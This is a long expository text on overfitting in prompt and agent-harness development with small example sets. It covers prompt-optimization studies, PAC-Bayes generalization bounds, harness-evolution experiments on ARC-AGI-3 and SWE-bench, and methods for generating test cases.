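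Choosing the prompt with the best score can't be the only reason for the gap between validation and test. In eight of the runs, Mitra and Mahmud's tool returned the last version of the prompt regardless of its score. Those runs gained an average of 7.8 points on validation and 3.4 on the test. In the nine other runs with revised prompts, the tool chose by validation score, and the average gains were 8.0 and 6.7. The samples are small and the first eight runs all used GPT-4o-mini, so this doesn't show that choosing by score is harmless. But the validation questions also served as feedback in every run, and feedback can fit a prompt to its examples even when the scores aren't used to choose the prompt.

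### Optimistic scores with more than one explanation

In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) gave AI models the larger job of improving an agent's whole harness. The four tasks included answering questions from office documents and working at a command line. The optimizing model could study individual development cases in detail. Each task also had between 36 and 98 validation cases, for which the model received only the overall score. The test cases stayed hidden until it submitted a final harness.

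In 115 of the 162 runs with a validation score, the submitted harness's test score was lower than the best validation score found during the search. If validation scores were as likely to be too low as too high, this would have happened in about 81 runs. Ursekar and colleagues conclude only that the best visible score is optimistic. Selection could have caused the pattern, but so could slightly harder test cases. There were only four tasks, and every run on a task used the same validation and test cases, so one mismatch in difficulty could shift dozens of runs in the same direction.

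Such mismatches are common in small sets. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025), the training set was somewhat easier than the test set for a dataset of logic puzzles and harder for a dataset of science questions. A team can roughly estimate the mismatch by scoring the original prompt on both sets, then subtract that estimate from the gap.

Sometimes the revised prompt does so badly that a mismatch can't explain the result. *MAGE* (2026) reports that prompts optimized by GEPA on 30 examples scored 34.0% on the test, while the unoptimized prompt scored 62.4%. Both scores come from the same 50 test questions, so question difficulty can't account for the difference, and a 28-point drop is large even for such a small test.

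*BayesPO* (2026) used only six examples, with mixed results. On one task, accuracy fell from 81% to 49% after the optimizer added a rule about answer length, which probably suited few cases beyond those six. On a task that asked for the second letter of a word, accuracy rose from 10% to 63%. The earlier prompt had drifted toward asking for the second-to-last letter, a mistake that a few examples are enough to expose.

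### Why prompts can generalize from little data

Prompt writing often works even with small sets of examples, and *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* offers a mathematical reason why. The argument extends the correction for nine versions, which gave each version an equal share of the 5% risk. A team could give a share to every prompt anyone could write, as long as it fixes the shares before seeing the examples and they add up to no more than 5%. The guarantee would then hold for whichever prompt the team chose, no matter how many it tried or how closely it studied the examples.

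Equal shares would be useless, because there are too many possible prompts. So the method, known as PAC-Bayes, gives larger shares to some prompts than to others. A language model can set the shares, since it assigns a probability to every piece of text and these probabilities add up to one. Ordinary instructions get relatively large shares, while gibberish and oddly specific rules get tiny ones. If the model gives a prompt probability $P$ and the prompt gets all $n$ examples right, its accuracy is at least

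$$(0.05\,P)^{1/n}$$

with 95% confidence.

In the paper's experiment on detecting hate speech, a language model that had read a one-sentence description of the task gave the prompt "Is this hate speech?" a probability of about one in 37 million, which is very high for one string of text among all the possible ones. A prompt with that probability and a score of 20 out of 20 would have a guaranteed accuracy of only 36%. With a score of 200 out of 200, the guarantee would be 90%.

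For a prompt that makes some mistakes, the usual formula is

$$\text{error on the task} \le \text{error on the examples} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P) + \ln(n/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where the guarantee holds with probability $1-\delta$. The $\ln(1/P)$ term is the price of choosing that prompt. A case patch raises it, because a model that knows only the general task would hardly expect a sentence about kettles.

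The experiment used Gemini 2.0 Flash and between 150 and 300 examples. The best guarantee from a related formula was an error rate of at most 46.8%, while the actual error on test data was 11.2%. The guarantee is too loose to rely on, but it does rule out higher error rates. The formula from Yu and colleagues, which treats every string of tokens alike, gives no guarantee with 300 examples, even for a five-token prompt.

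Of two prompts from the same experiment, the one with the lower error rate in development had the higher error rate on the test. Optimizing for accuracy alone produced a long question that listed race, religion and other characteristics and asked about the intent to cause harm. Its error rate was 8.7% in development and 14.1% on the test. Requiring the prompt to be probable as well produced "Is this hate speech?", with error rates of 13.1% in development and 11.2% on the test. The ranking could be luck, because the confidence intervals for the test results overlap and these results come from a single dataset. Still, the second prompt showed no sign of overfitting after 200 steps of automated search.

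Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, also found almost no gap with hospital discharge summaries. Three differently worded prompts extracted the same 17 facts from each note, such as whether the patient had a kidney injury, with "yes", "no" or "not documented" as the possible answers. One prompt often disagreed with the other two on certain facts, so a language model revised it in two rounds using 150 notes. The targeted disagreements fell from 547 to 75. Murin then checked the result once, on another 150 notes.

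The median kappa between prompts was 0.70 on both sets of notes, and between 0.65 and 0.67 on later samples of 500 to 5,000 notes. Kappa measures agreement between two raters and is 0 at chance level and 1 when they always agree.

This is weaker evidence against overfitting than it may seem, because the study had no correct answers to compare with. Three prompts can agree with each other and all be wrong. The median also covers many facts and pairs of prompts, so the improvement on the targeted facts could have shrunk on new notes without changing the median much. The study supports only a narrower conclusion, that after one prompt was revised twice using 150 notes, the agreement between prompts did not vanish on the next 150.

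### What separates large gaps from small ones

The evidence is clearest for the number of examples, because Hu and Tang varied it while keeping the rest of the procedure the same. The other studies loosely fit the pattern that smaller sets give more misleading scores. The most misleading scores came from sets of 6 to 32 examples, and the two studies with little or no gap used at least 150. But these studies also differ in their tasks, models and measures, so they don't establish a safe number of examples. Some of Mitra and Mahmud's revisions transferred well even with 32 validation questions or fewer.

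Those successes suggest that the amount of real improvement available matters as much as the number of examples. The prompt for the second-letter task had one large fault, and fixing it helped on nearly every input. An improvement of 50 points is visible on a handful of examples, and luck adds little to it. Once the obvious faults are gone, the remaining versions differ by a point or two, so $s$ in the formula has shrunk, but $e$, the error of a score on 20 examples, is as large as before. The last few points gained in a long tuning effort are therefore the least trustworthy, even though the score is at its highest.

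The content of a revision also matters, though the evidence for this is less conclusive. The length rule in *BayesPO* and the long hate-speech question were both specific, and both did worse on new data than in development. *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) compared six optimizers on eight image benchmarks and found the smallest average gap for one that rewrites prompts around patterns that recur across many failures. The paper attributes the smaller gap to the use of these patterns, but the optimizers differ in other ways that might also have helped.

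The number of attempts may matter less than people expect. Murin's prompt went through two rounds of revision and the hate-speech prompt through 200 steps, and neither showed much sign of overfitting. The inflation given by the selection formula also grows slowly with the number of versions. A long search is riskier when whoever is writing the prompt gets the same few examples as feedback in every round.

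The size of the gap also depends on how similar the held-out examples are to the development examples. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) reports that the agent gained less on 500 test tasks than on the 24 validation tasks used to choose its prompt. None of the test tasks shared a topic with the development tasks. Murin's held-out notes, by contrast, came from the same hospital database as the development notes, so testing on them could not reveal the kind of loss on related tasks that *TextReg* describes.

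The sixth version of the email team's prompt got 17 of 20 emails right with a few general instructions. A prompt that is right only half the time would score 17 or more about once in 780 attempts, and the best of 30 such prompts would do so only 4% of the time. If the 20 emails are at all typical, that score was good evidence that the basic approach works. The rise from 17 to 20 came from the three case patches, so it is hardly evidence of improvement.

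## When the whole system is built around a few known tasks

Suppose the email team goes beyond sorting and builds an agent that reads each email, looks up the order and drafts a reply. The 20 familiar emails now influence the harness as well as the prompt. They suggest which tools the model needs, how much of each email it should receive, what it should remember and when it should stop.

| Part of the harness | What the team builds | Why it seems enough | An email that defeats it |
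|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | A search by order number | All 20 emails give the number | A customer gives only a name and a date |
| Input | The text, without attachments | None of the 20 depends on a picture | "See photo. Is this what you call a lamp?" |
| Memory | A blank record for every email | All 20 are first messages | "As I told you on Monday, it still isn't here" |
| Stopping | At most three searches | None of the 20 needs more | A question about an order sent in five parcels |

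Anyone who reads the prompt can see a case patch, but these choices are harder to notice because each one leaves something out. Rewording the prompt won't help, since the model can't judge a photo it never receives. The failures are also easy to misread. If the agent answers the lamp complaint by asking what is wrong with the lamp, a colleague will probably blame the model.

Harnesses are still worth working on. Guo and colleagues point to SWE-agent, a code-repair system whose developers substantially improved its results by redesigning the interface between model and computer while keeping the same model. The email team needs to know whether such gains extend to tasks that nobody had in mind during the design.

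### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a useful benchmark here because its tasks are meant to be unfamiliar. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that makes reasoning tests for AI, describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each task is a small turn-based game on a 64 by 64 grid of colored cells. The agent can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move, but nobody tells it the rules or the goal, and it has to work out both by playing. There are 25 public games and 110 private ones, half of which the foundation uses to test commercial models and half for a competition.

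The score depends on how many actions the agent takes. If a typical successful person finished a level in $h$ actions and the agent needs $a$, the agent earns

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

of the credit for that level, with a small bonus for beating the person. Taking twice as many actions therefore earns 25%, and an unfinished level earns nothing. Later levels count for more. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, people could solve every game, while the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

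Building a harness for these games involves the same kinds of decisions as building the email agent. The harness can present the grid as a picture, text or a list of objects, and it can keep every past move or only the latest ones. It can also include guesses about what the games are like. For example, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* describes a competition entry whose exploratory clicks favored small, rare-colored shapes that looked like buttons. This should help in games with buttons but waste moves in games without them.

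*ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes two ways to overfit to the benchmark. Task-specific overfitting means training or configuring an agent with knowledge of particular games and then testing it on those games. The foundation demonstrated the extreme case with a harness that replays recorded human moves and scores 100% on every public game. Domain-specific overfitting means preparing an agent for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, for instance by training it on thousands of imitations or writing strategies for such puzzles into the harness. Such an agent may do well on private games its developers have never seen without being any better at other tasks.

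Held-out games can expose task-specific overfitting but not domain-specific overfitting, because they come from the same domain. Whether domain-specific overfitting matters depends on what the developer wants to claim. The foundation objects to it because the benchmark is supposed to measure general intelligence. The email team has no reason to object, since it wants an agent that handles every email to this shop and nothing else.

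### The test with TR87 and BP35

Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. It then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not had access to. One harness, from Duke University, let the model run Python code to search and analyze the record of its own moves. On a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with the Duke harness. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% both with and without the harness.

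Neither TR87 nor BP35 was one of the three games the harness targeted. It helped enormously with TR87 and not at all with BP35, so its benefits transferred unevenly to unfamiliar games. The foundation calls this "clear evidence" that a harness's performance on games it was built for does not carry over to new ones, but the TR87 result counts against the idea that nothing carries over. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the 97.1% as a result on a known environment, which makes the foundation's case look stronger than it is.

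BP35 may also just be a hard game. In later experiments in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the newer Claude Opus 4.8 scored at most 8.8% on it across four setups. One of those setups revised its own harness while playing BP35, so a harness designed for other games can't explain that setup's low score.

A better test would compare the average score on the three target games with the average on the other 22, and the available figures allow a rough comparison. The Duke harness solved all three target games about as efficiently as people do, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an agent by the same four researchers that scored 50.2% on the whole public set. If that agent earned full marks on the three target games, it averaged about 43% on the others. That would be a large drop, but still far above what models managed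 at the time without such a harness. The 43% is only a rough estimate, because the leaderboard entry is self-reported and may be for a different version of the harness.

Competitors had similar experiences. The third-place author in the first stage of the 2026 competition found that results on public games poorly predicted leaderboard scores, which are based on private games. For their best run, the author switched off the extra components that generated and compared possible moves. The winning team reported that hand-made tools hurt its model, which did better when it improvised. These are developers' impressions, not controlled comparisons.

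### Twenty-seven harnesses and their revisions

Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, ran a more careful experiment on the same benchmark. They had AI models build and revise the harnesses, which allowed them to repeat the whole process 27 times. Each run followed the same steps:

1. A model writes a complete harness for ARC-AGI-3 games, using an ordinary coding tool, and repairs it if it doesn't run properly on two of the five development games.
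2. The harness plays all five development games, with the same model choosing the moves.
3. The model receives the code, the records of play, the scores and the costs. It may change anything or leave the harness alone.
4. The revised harness plays the five games again, and the model gets a second chance to revise it.

Lehmann and Vahdati call each harness and its two revisions a lineage. Nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, with three lineages each, produced 81 harness versions. Every version also played 20 other public games, whose results were never given to the model doing the revising.

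To compare progress on the two sets, Lehmann and Vahdati define the harness adaptation gap. If $J(H_0)$ is the average score of the original harness and $J(H_2)$ the average after two revisions, the gap is

$$G_2 = \left[J_{\text{dev}}(H_2)-J_{\text{dev}}(H_0)\right]-\left[J_{\text{test}}(H_2)-J_{\text{test}}(H_0)\right].$$

This is the generalization gap after the revisions minus the gap before them, so a difference in difficulty between the two sets of games cancels out.

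| | Original harness | After two revisions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five development games | 26.13 | 34.55 | 8.42 |
| 20 held-out games | 24.54 | 27.34 | 2.80 |

The gap is 5.62 points (95% interval 1.78 to 9.77), so two-thirds of the apparent improvement did not extend to new games. This is fairly good evidence that scores on the development games overstated progress. The study leaves open whether the revisions helped on new games at all, because the interval for the held-out gain, −1.44 to 7.35, includes zero. With 27 lineages, the experiment could reliably detect only average changes of about 6.5 points or more.

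These intervals reflect the variation between lineages but not the choice of games, so a different set of five might have given a different gap. Leaving out one development game at a time gave estimates from 3.02 to 7.84. When Lehmann and Vahdati excluded games affected by technical interruptions, the gap was 4.21 and its interval just reached zero.

The most likely cause of this gap is that the feedback led the models to fit their harnesses to the five games they could study. The selection effect that may have made validation scores optimistic in HarnessOpt-Bench can't explain it, because the last revision counted even if an earlier one had scored higher.

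The averages also hide large changes in individual lineages. Fifteen lineages improved on the held-out games and 12 got worse. Many of these changes are small enough to be noise, since ten runs of one unchanged harness had a standard deviation of about four points. But repeated runs confirmed a gain of roughly 31 points in one lineage and a loss of roughly 17 in another.

Two lineages that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol show that revisions to how a system handles memory can greatly raise or lower its held-out score. In one, the model replaced a chain of calls, each continuing from the last, with independent calls and a limited set of notes. The cost per game fell from about $31 to $7, and the held-out score fell from 43.95 to 21.99. In the other, a revision changed how the harness handled memory, observations and the number of moves allowed, and the held-out score rose from 29.24 to 53.56 at almost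 the same cost.

### Keeping the older version

The models could have left a harness unchanged, but they never did. Each of the 54 revisions added or removed at least 84 lines of code, and the median was 449. All of the revisions addressed problems that had appeared in the development games, and all of the revised harnesses ran properly, but this did not guarantee an improvement.

Lehmann and Vahdati then tried using whichever of the three versions had the highest development score, keeping the older one in a tie. This rule kept the original harness in nine lineages and the first revision in six. The average held-out gain rose from 2.80 points to 4.53, with an interval from 0.81 to 8.68, and the number of lineages that got worse fell from 12 to five. Perfect choices would have gained 6.13 points.

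Scores from only five games could guide the choice between versions, probably because the versions were sometimes 20 or 30 points apart. Such scores can be useful for deciding whether to keep a harness even when they overstate how much it has improved.

The rule has yet to pass a fair test, because Lehmann and Vahdati specified it after the held-out results were available. Its advantage over always using the last revision was also small, at 1.72 points, and the harnesses selected with it cost more to run. But the rule takes little work to apply. The email team could save each version of its agent, rerun the older ones whenever it makes a change, and go back if the new one does worse.

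Stronger models may need less protection of this kind. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the study, built harnesses with final scores between 92.6 and 97.6 on the held-out games. Three of the nine combinations scored close to zero throughout, which pulled the averages down. Without those three, the held-out gain was 4.82 points and the gap was 8.52.

### When revised harnesses transfer

Other studies of automatic harness revision, often called harness evolution, reach different conclusions about transfer. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier work often revised a harness using the same tasks on which it reported the final score. They used separate tasks for revision and testing, drawn from the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. They revised the harness on 45 tasks with an automatic method called AHE, chose the best version on another 10, and tested it on the remaining 34.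 Across three models, average success on the test was 63.2% both before and after revision.

Wang and colleagues call this severe overfitting, but their other results suggest a simpler explanation, which is that AHE had little gain to lose. When it used all 89 tasks for both revision and testing, success on the first attempt rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%. By comparison, the original harness solved 82.0% of the tasks when given five attempts at each and allowed to keep one that passed the task's checks. As Wang and colleagues suggest, a plain command line may already be enough for most tasks these models can do.

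In a worse case, Lehmann and Vahdati report that one schedule in SEAGym, a test environment for agents that revise themselves, completed 39 of 40 harness updates while success on the test tasks fell by 14.5 points. A team that monitored only whether updates were completed would have thought the process was working.

*Harness Compass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a revised harness can transfer. Its method revised a harness for GPT-5.4 using 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real problems in Python projects, and left the other 450 tasks for testing. A filter rejects any change that mentions a particular task, test or private function, or that takes effect only when certain words appear. The model that writes the revisions must also assess whether each change would help with a software library it has never seen.

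Zhang and colleagues also added the parts of their method one at a time. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, and the last column applies Lehmann and Vahdati's formula to the results.

| Harness | 50 tasks used for revision | 450 held-out tasks | Adaptation gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 54.0 | 51.6 | – |
| Revised by AHE | 63.0 | 54.7 | 5.9 |
| HarnessCompass, filter only | 62.0 | 58.4 | 1.2 |
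| Filter and the agent's own complaints | 66.0 | 55.8 | 7.8 |
| Full HarnessCompass | 66.0 | 60.4 | 3.2 |

The fourth row comes from asking the agent what had been awkward about the harness and using its answers to guide revisions. This raised the score on the 50 familiar tasks by four points but lowered the held-out score by 2.6. The full method also revises the tools separately from the instructions, then merges the changes and drops any that conflict or seem too narrow. It recovered the held-out loss but left the score on the 50 tasks unchanged, so someone looking only at those tasks would have missed the improvement.

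The finished harness also helped Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not used to develop it. Success on the 450 tasks rose from 70.2% to 73.6%. This gain of 3.4 points was smaller than the 8.8 points for GPT-5.4, so some of the benefit may have been specific to GPT-5.4, the original model.

These results are encouraging, but the new tasks were not very different from the old ones. All 500 tasks come from 12 Python projects, and 231 of them come from Django. Because Zhang and colleagues drew their 50 tasks at random, most of the held-out tasks are new problems in familiar projects. The filter's question is about libraries the model has never seen, but the experiment mostly didn't test that.

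The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Both tested AHE, which gained nothing on 34 held-out command-line tasks and 3.1 points on 450 held-out repair tasks. With only 34 tasks, each accounts for about three points, so Wang and colleagues could easily have missed a gain of that size.

### Adapting to each new task

Wang and colleagues did find large gains on ARC-AGI-3, where they let the model revise its harness separately for each game while playing it. Claude Opus 4.8's score on the public games rose from 43.3% to 77.5%, and the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 21.1% to 38.2%. Because the revisions were made for each game, these gains don't show that a harness built for one game works on another. But a harness that fits only one task is less of a problem if the system can produce another for the next task.

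This depends on the task providing useful feedback. The games show when the agent has finished a level, so the model can tell whether a new tool helped. An email agent usually gets no such signal after drafting a reply, and the customer's reaction may arrive days later or not at all. So the email team can't rely on its agent to notice that the search by order number is inadequate.

Notes that an agent keeps from earlier tasks don't necessarily help with new ones either. In *Continual-ARC*, Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) gave models a long series of grid puzzles and measured how much feedback, in the form of worked examples and wrong attempts, they needed to solve each one. With expert advice on what to record, a harness using GLM-5.3 Flash needed 74% less feedback on new instances of familiar puzzles. On unfamiliar puzzles it needed 7% less, which was not statistically distinguishable from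 zero. Training a smaller model's weights to imitate GLM-5.3 Flash reduced the feedback needed on unfamiliar puzzles by 29%. Both models are modest by current standards, so larger ones may benefit more from their notes.

### A claim about a system or about a model

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 have risen from below 1% to nearly perfect in eight months. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists GPT-6.2 at 100% in November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. But a model's score also depends on the software that connects it to the games.

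ARC Prize now recognizes two versions of that software, after a dispute about what the benchmark should measure. At launch, the foundation said its official leaderboard would not use harnesses, because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence rather than that of the people who prepared it for the games. Every model got the same few lines of instructions and no tools.

In July, Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders of OpenAI objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the foundation's test software was itself a harness that suited OpenAI's models badly. The software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once the record grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out each game again at every turn. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing the oldest part of the record raised Sol's score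 on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products, and neither contains any advice about puzzles.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that a harness is not allowed if it was made for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format. He said general settings are acceptable if a company offers them to all its customers and did not develop them for ARC-AGI-3.

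ARC Prize's testing policy now allows two test conditions, with results labeled and reported separately. The Standard harness is a minimal interface, the same for every company's models, in which a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses each company's own features for managing a long record, such as the two settings OpenAI requested.

The choice of harness can affect a model's score more than its reasoning effort does. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the private games with the Standard harness at maximum reasoning effort. With the Provider Adapter, it scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none", and 99.9% at best. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including its own, compared that 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from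 the Standard harness. When both models use the Standard harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%. That is still a huge improvement, but part of the larger difference came from the change of harness.

A claim about a system covers a model together with its harness. Buyers of a product get both, so the seller may specialize the harness as much as it likes and report the result. A claim about a model, however, implies that the ability will remain when other people use the model with different software. If the score depends on a harness made for the test, the claim is misleading, because those users won't have that harness.

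Every score still depends partly on the software around the model, because the model can't play a game without it. OpenAI is right that a minimal harness can hide an ability, and the foundation is right that a specialized one can supply what the model lacks. Chollet's way of separating the two, by whether anyone designed the harness with the test in mind, is sensible. By that standard, GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% is good evidence about the model, at least for people who use it with OpenAI's settings, because those settings are general and the games were private.

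A harness called Tycho scored 100% on the 25 public games, but its developers, who include Lehmann and Vahdati, used all 25 when choosing how it should play. The score therefore shows only what Tycho can do on those games. Showing more would require testing it on private games.

Comparing public and private scores does not isolate overfitting either, because the two sets also differ in difficulty. ARC Prize's launch paper says that the public games are easier, while its current testing policy says that they are harder.

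The email team only needs to make a claim about its system. The shop doesn't care whether the model could answer its customers using another company's software, so building a search tool for the shop's own order records is ordinary good engineering. But "our agent can answer the shop's emails" is a claim about the whole inbox, and 20 first messages with order numbers and no photos are too narrow a test to support it. If the team announces that the model can handle customer service, that claim is even broader because it also covers shops with other records and other customers.

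The team can just as easily make the opposite mistake. After the agent mishandles several complaints that came with photos, the team may conclude that the model can't recognize a broken lamp, when the harness never passed the photos to the model.

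## Finding cases the developers did not think of

A prompt can do badly in use without any overfitting. Suppose the email team tests its sorting prompt on hundreds of new messages from the same folder as the original 20 and gets 95% right. But the folder holds only first messages in English that make a single request, and such emails are just 60% of the inbox. If the prompt gets half of the other 40% right, its accuracy on the whole inbox is

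$$0.60 \times 0.95 + 0.40 \times 0.50 = 0.77.$$

The team measures 95% accuracy, but the true figure is 77%. Until the team tests the other kinds, it knows only that accuracy on the inbox is between 57% (if the prompt gets all of them wrong) and 97% (if it gets all of them right).

### Sampling real inputs

The most direct remedy is to draw emails at random from the inbox. Someone who knows the business picks the right group for each one and notes what kind of email it is. For 200 emails, the result might look like this, with each email counted under only one kind.

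| Kind of email | Among the 20 development emails | In a random sample of 200 | Sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| First message, in English, one request | 20 | 120 | 114 |
| Two requests | 0 | 30 | 12 |
| In Spanish | 0 | 20 | 12 |
| Follow-up to an earlier email | 0 | 20 | 12 |
| Makes sense only with a photo | 0 | 10 | 4 |

The prompt sorted 154 of the 200 correctly, or 77%. Of the 46 errors, 40 came from kinds that the development set lacked.

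A random sample contains each kind of email in roughly its real proportion, so it has few examples of the rare kinds. Getting four out of ten photo emails right is consistent with an accuracy on such emails anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The team could look for 90 more photo emails, of which the prompt might get 36 right. The raw score on all 290 emails would then fall from 77% to 66%, although the prompt hasn't changed. To estimate accuracy on the inbox, the team has to multiply the accuracy on each kind by that kind's share of the inbox and add the results, which gives 77% again.

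A random sample of 200 emails has an 82% chance of missing a kind that makes up one email in 1,000. To find rare but serious kinds, such as reports of a toaster catching fire, the team can search the inbox for words like "smoke" or ask the support staff which emails they find hardest to place. Past emails also can't include questions about next month's new products. Some teams can't read their customers' messages at all, as several of Microsoft's developers reported.

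### Filling the empty combinations

When real emails are scarce, a team can list the ways emails differ and write examples of the combinations it lacks. The email team might list the four groups, two languages, one or two requests, first message or follow-up, and photo or no photo. That makes 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 combinations, and the 20 development emails cover at most four of them.

Each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of combinations. Software testers often cover every pair of values, such as Spanish with a photo, rather than every combination, and eight well-chosen emails can do that here. Those eight could miss a failure that occurs only when three features are combined, such as in a Spanish follow-up with two requests.

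Writing the missing emails can also alert the team to decisions that the prompt leaves open, such as where to send an email that asks for both a refund and a new password.

This method can't supply a feature that nobody listed. If the team never thinks of people who write on behalf of an elderly parent, all 64 emails will come from customers writing for themselves. The method also doesn't show how common each combination is, so accuracy on the 64 emails can differ from accuracy on the inbox.

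### Changing an input on purpose

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, offered testers a ready-made list. Their method, CheckList, is a grid. The rows are ten abilities that most language tasks call for, such as handling negation, names, typos and the order of events. The columns are three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple inputs with known answers. A model that judges sentiment should not call "The food is not poor" negative.
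- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing one city with another.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should affect the answer in a known way, or at least not push it the wrong way. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make it more positive.

Invariance and directional tests don't require anyone to label the inputs, so a team can run them on thousands of real emails. For the email prompt, replacing "kettle" with "lamp" or adding "I logged in this morning" should not change the email's group. Replacing "Please send another one" with "Please give me my money back" should change the group to refund. Adding the sentence about logging in would quickly expose the team's login rule. But a prompt that puts an email in the same wrong group before and after a change passes the invariance test, so the team still needs some labeled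 emails.

Ribeiro and colleagues used CheckList to test sentiment services sold by Microsoft, Google and Amazon. All three failed at least 90% of the time on sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." Changing a place name altered Google's answer in about a fifth of cases. Two research models failed simple tests of negation, even though they were more than 91% accurate on ordinary held-out sentences that contained a negation, which can be easy to judge from their other words.

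Those models are obsolete, and current ones would probably pass most of these tests. The results about the testers are more likely to still apply. In one experiment, 18 people with experience in language technology each spent two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. A third of them worked unaided, a third received the list of abilities, and a third received both the list and templates for producing many variants of a sentence. The table gives the averages per person.

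| | Unaided | With the list | With the list and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth investigating | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the list alone. Participants rated the severity of their own bugs, but a new person who rated the same bugs reached nearly identical totals.

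CheckList also helped people who already tested carefully. The Microsoft team behind one of the services had its own benchmarks for problems such as negation and emojis, and had been fixing customers' bugs for years. In a five-hour session, it came up with about 30 tests, ran about 20 of them, and found many bugs it hadn't known about.

### Cases written by a model

Inventing tests takes time and imagination, and a language model can do part of the work. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) introduced an early version of this approach, AdaTest, in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*. A model proposes tests, a person checks and organizes them, and that feedback steers the model toward better ones. In their experiments on eight tasks, AdaTest made people five to ten times more effective at finding bugs than existing methods did.

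PromptPex, from Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues (2025), in *PromptPex*, needs only the prompt itself:

1. A model reads the prompt and writes down what counts as a valid input and which rules the output must follow.
2. It writes the opposite of each rule.
3. It writes test inputs aimed at each rule and each opposite.
4. The prompt runs on these inputs, and another model judges whether each output complies with the prompt.

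One of the tested prompts asks a model to label a word in a sentence with its part of speech and return only the label. An opposite rule led to a test with the word "play", which can be more than one part of speech and so might cause a model to return extra text. Across 22 prompts and four models, PromptPex's tests produced rule-breaking outputs more often than tests written by a model that had careful instructions but no extracted rules. Tests based on opposite rules exposed the most failures.

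PromptPex checks compliance but not correctness, because the judge receives the prompt and the output without the input. A model given the email prompt could answer "refund" to every message and pass, because "refund" is one of the four permitted names.

Since the rules come from the prompt, PromptPex also mostly misses requirements that the developer forgot to state. The extracted rules can still reveal a few of them. For a prompt that sorts news articles, the model added rules about what to do when an article fits several categories and whether the answer may include an explanation, neither of which the developer had specified. Anyone who read the extracted rules could have noticed these gaps before running any tests.

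The more recent *AdaT²* (2026) generates tests for customer-service agents and counts how many of the policy's explicit boundaries the tests cover, and on which sides. Covering both sides of a 30-day return limit, for example, would take one customer who writes on day 30 and another who writes on day 31.

### A test set that grows with the prompt

Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, built a tool that combines generated cases with a person's judgment. They began by interviewing five practitioners who work on products such as banking chatbots and summaries of call-center conversations. All five described constantly revising their prompts, as colleagues and early users kept running into cases nobody had expected. One said, "For two months, all I did was tweak and tune prompts."

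The practitioners' test cases were often just a list in a shared document. Some teams sorted them into easy, medium and hard, or collected off-topic and abusive messages. At one company, three developers tried roughly 100 queries in sessions of an hour or two and then settled on the prompt. Another practitioner could arrange a proper human review only about once a month and otherwise relied on gut feeling.

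The tool turns this cycle into five steps:

1. A model reads the current prompt and writes inputs that the prompt is likely to handle badly.
2. The user marks each answer as correct or incorrect and gives a reason for any that are incorrect.
3. The tool writes three similar inputs, so the user can check whether the reason applies beyond the original case.
4. The tool suggests a revision of the prompt, which the user can edit or reject.
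5. The new cases join the test set, and the tool runs the revised prompt on the whole set and shows the old and new answers side by side.

The third step guards against case patches. If the email team gave "kettles are a delivery matter" as its reason, the tool might respond with a case where a customer wants to return a kettle.

Lee and Kahng first tested the tool without people, using fixed moderation policies in place of a user's judgment. One cycle raised accuracy from 40.3% to 50.2% on 20 real comments not used in the revision. Without the reasons and the similar inputs, accuracy reached only 42.8%. In a longer run, accuracy peaked at 59.1% after seven cycles.

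They then recruited 16 people through university mailing lists, all with some background in AI. Each participant wrote instructions for moderating comments on two websites, a campus forum and a restaurant review site, with up to ten minutes for each. They used the full tool for one site and a plain editor for the other, where they had to invent their own test cases. Both versions started with the same three examples. Afterwards, each participant labeled 20 real comments as acceptable or problematic, and Lee and Kahng compared these labels with the answers the participant's prompt produced.

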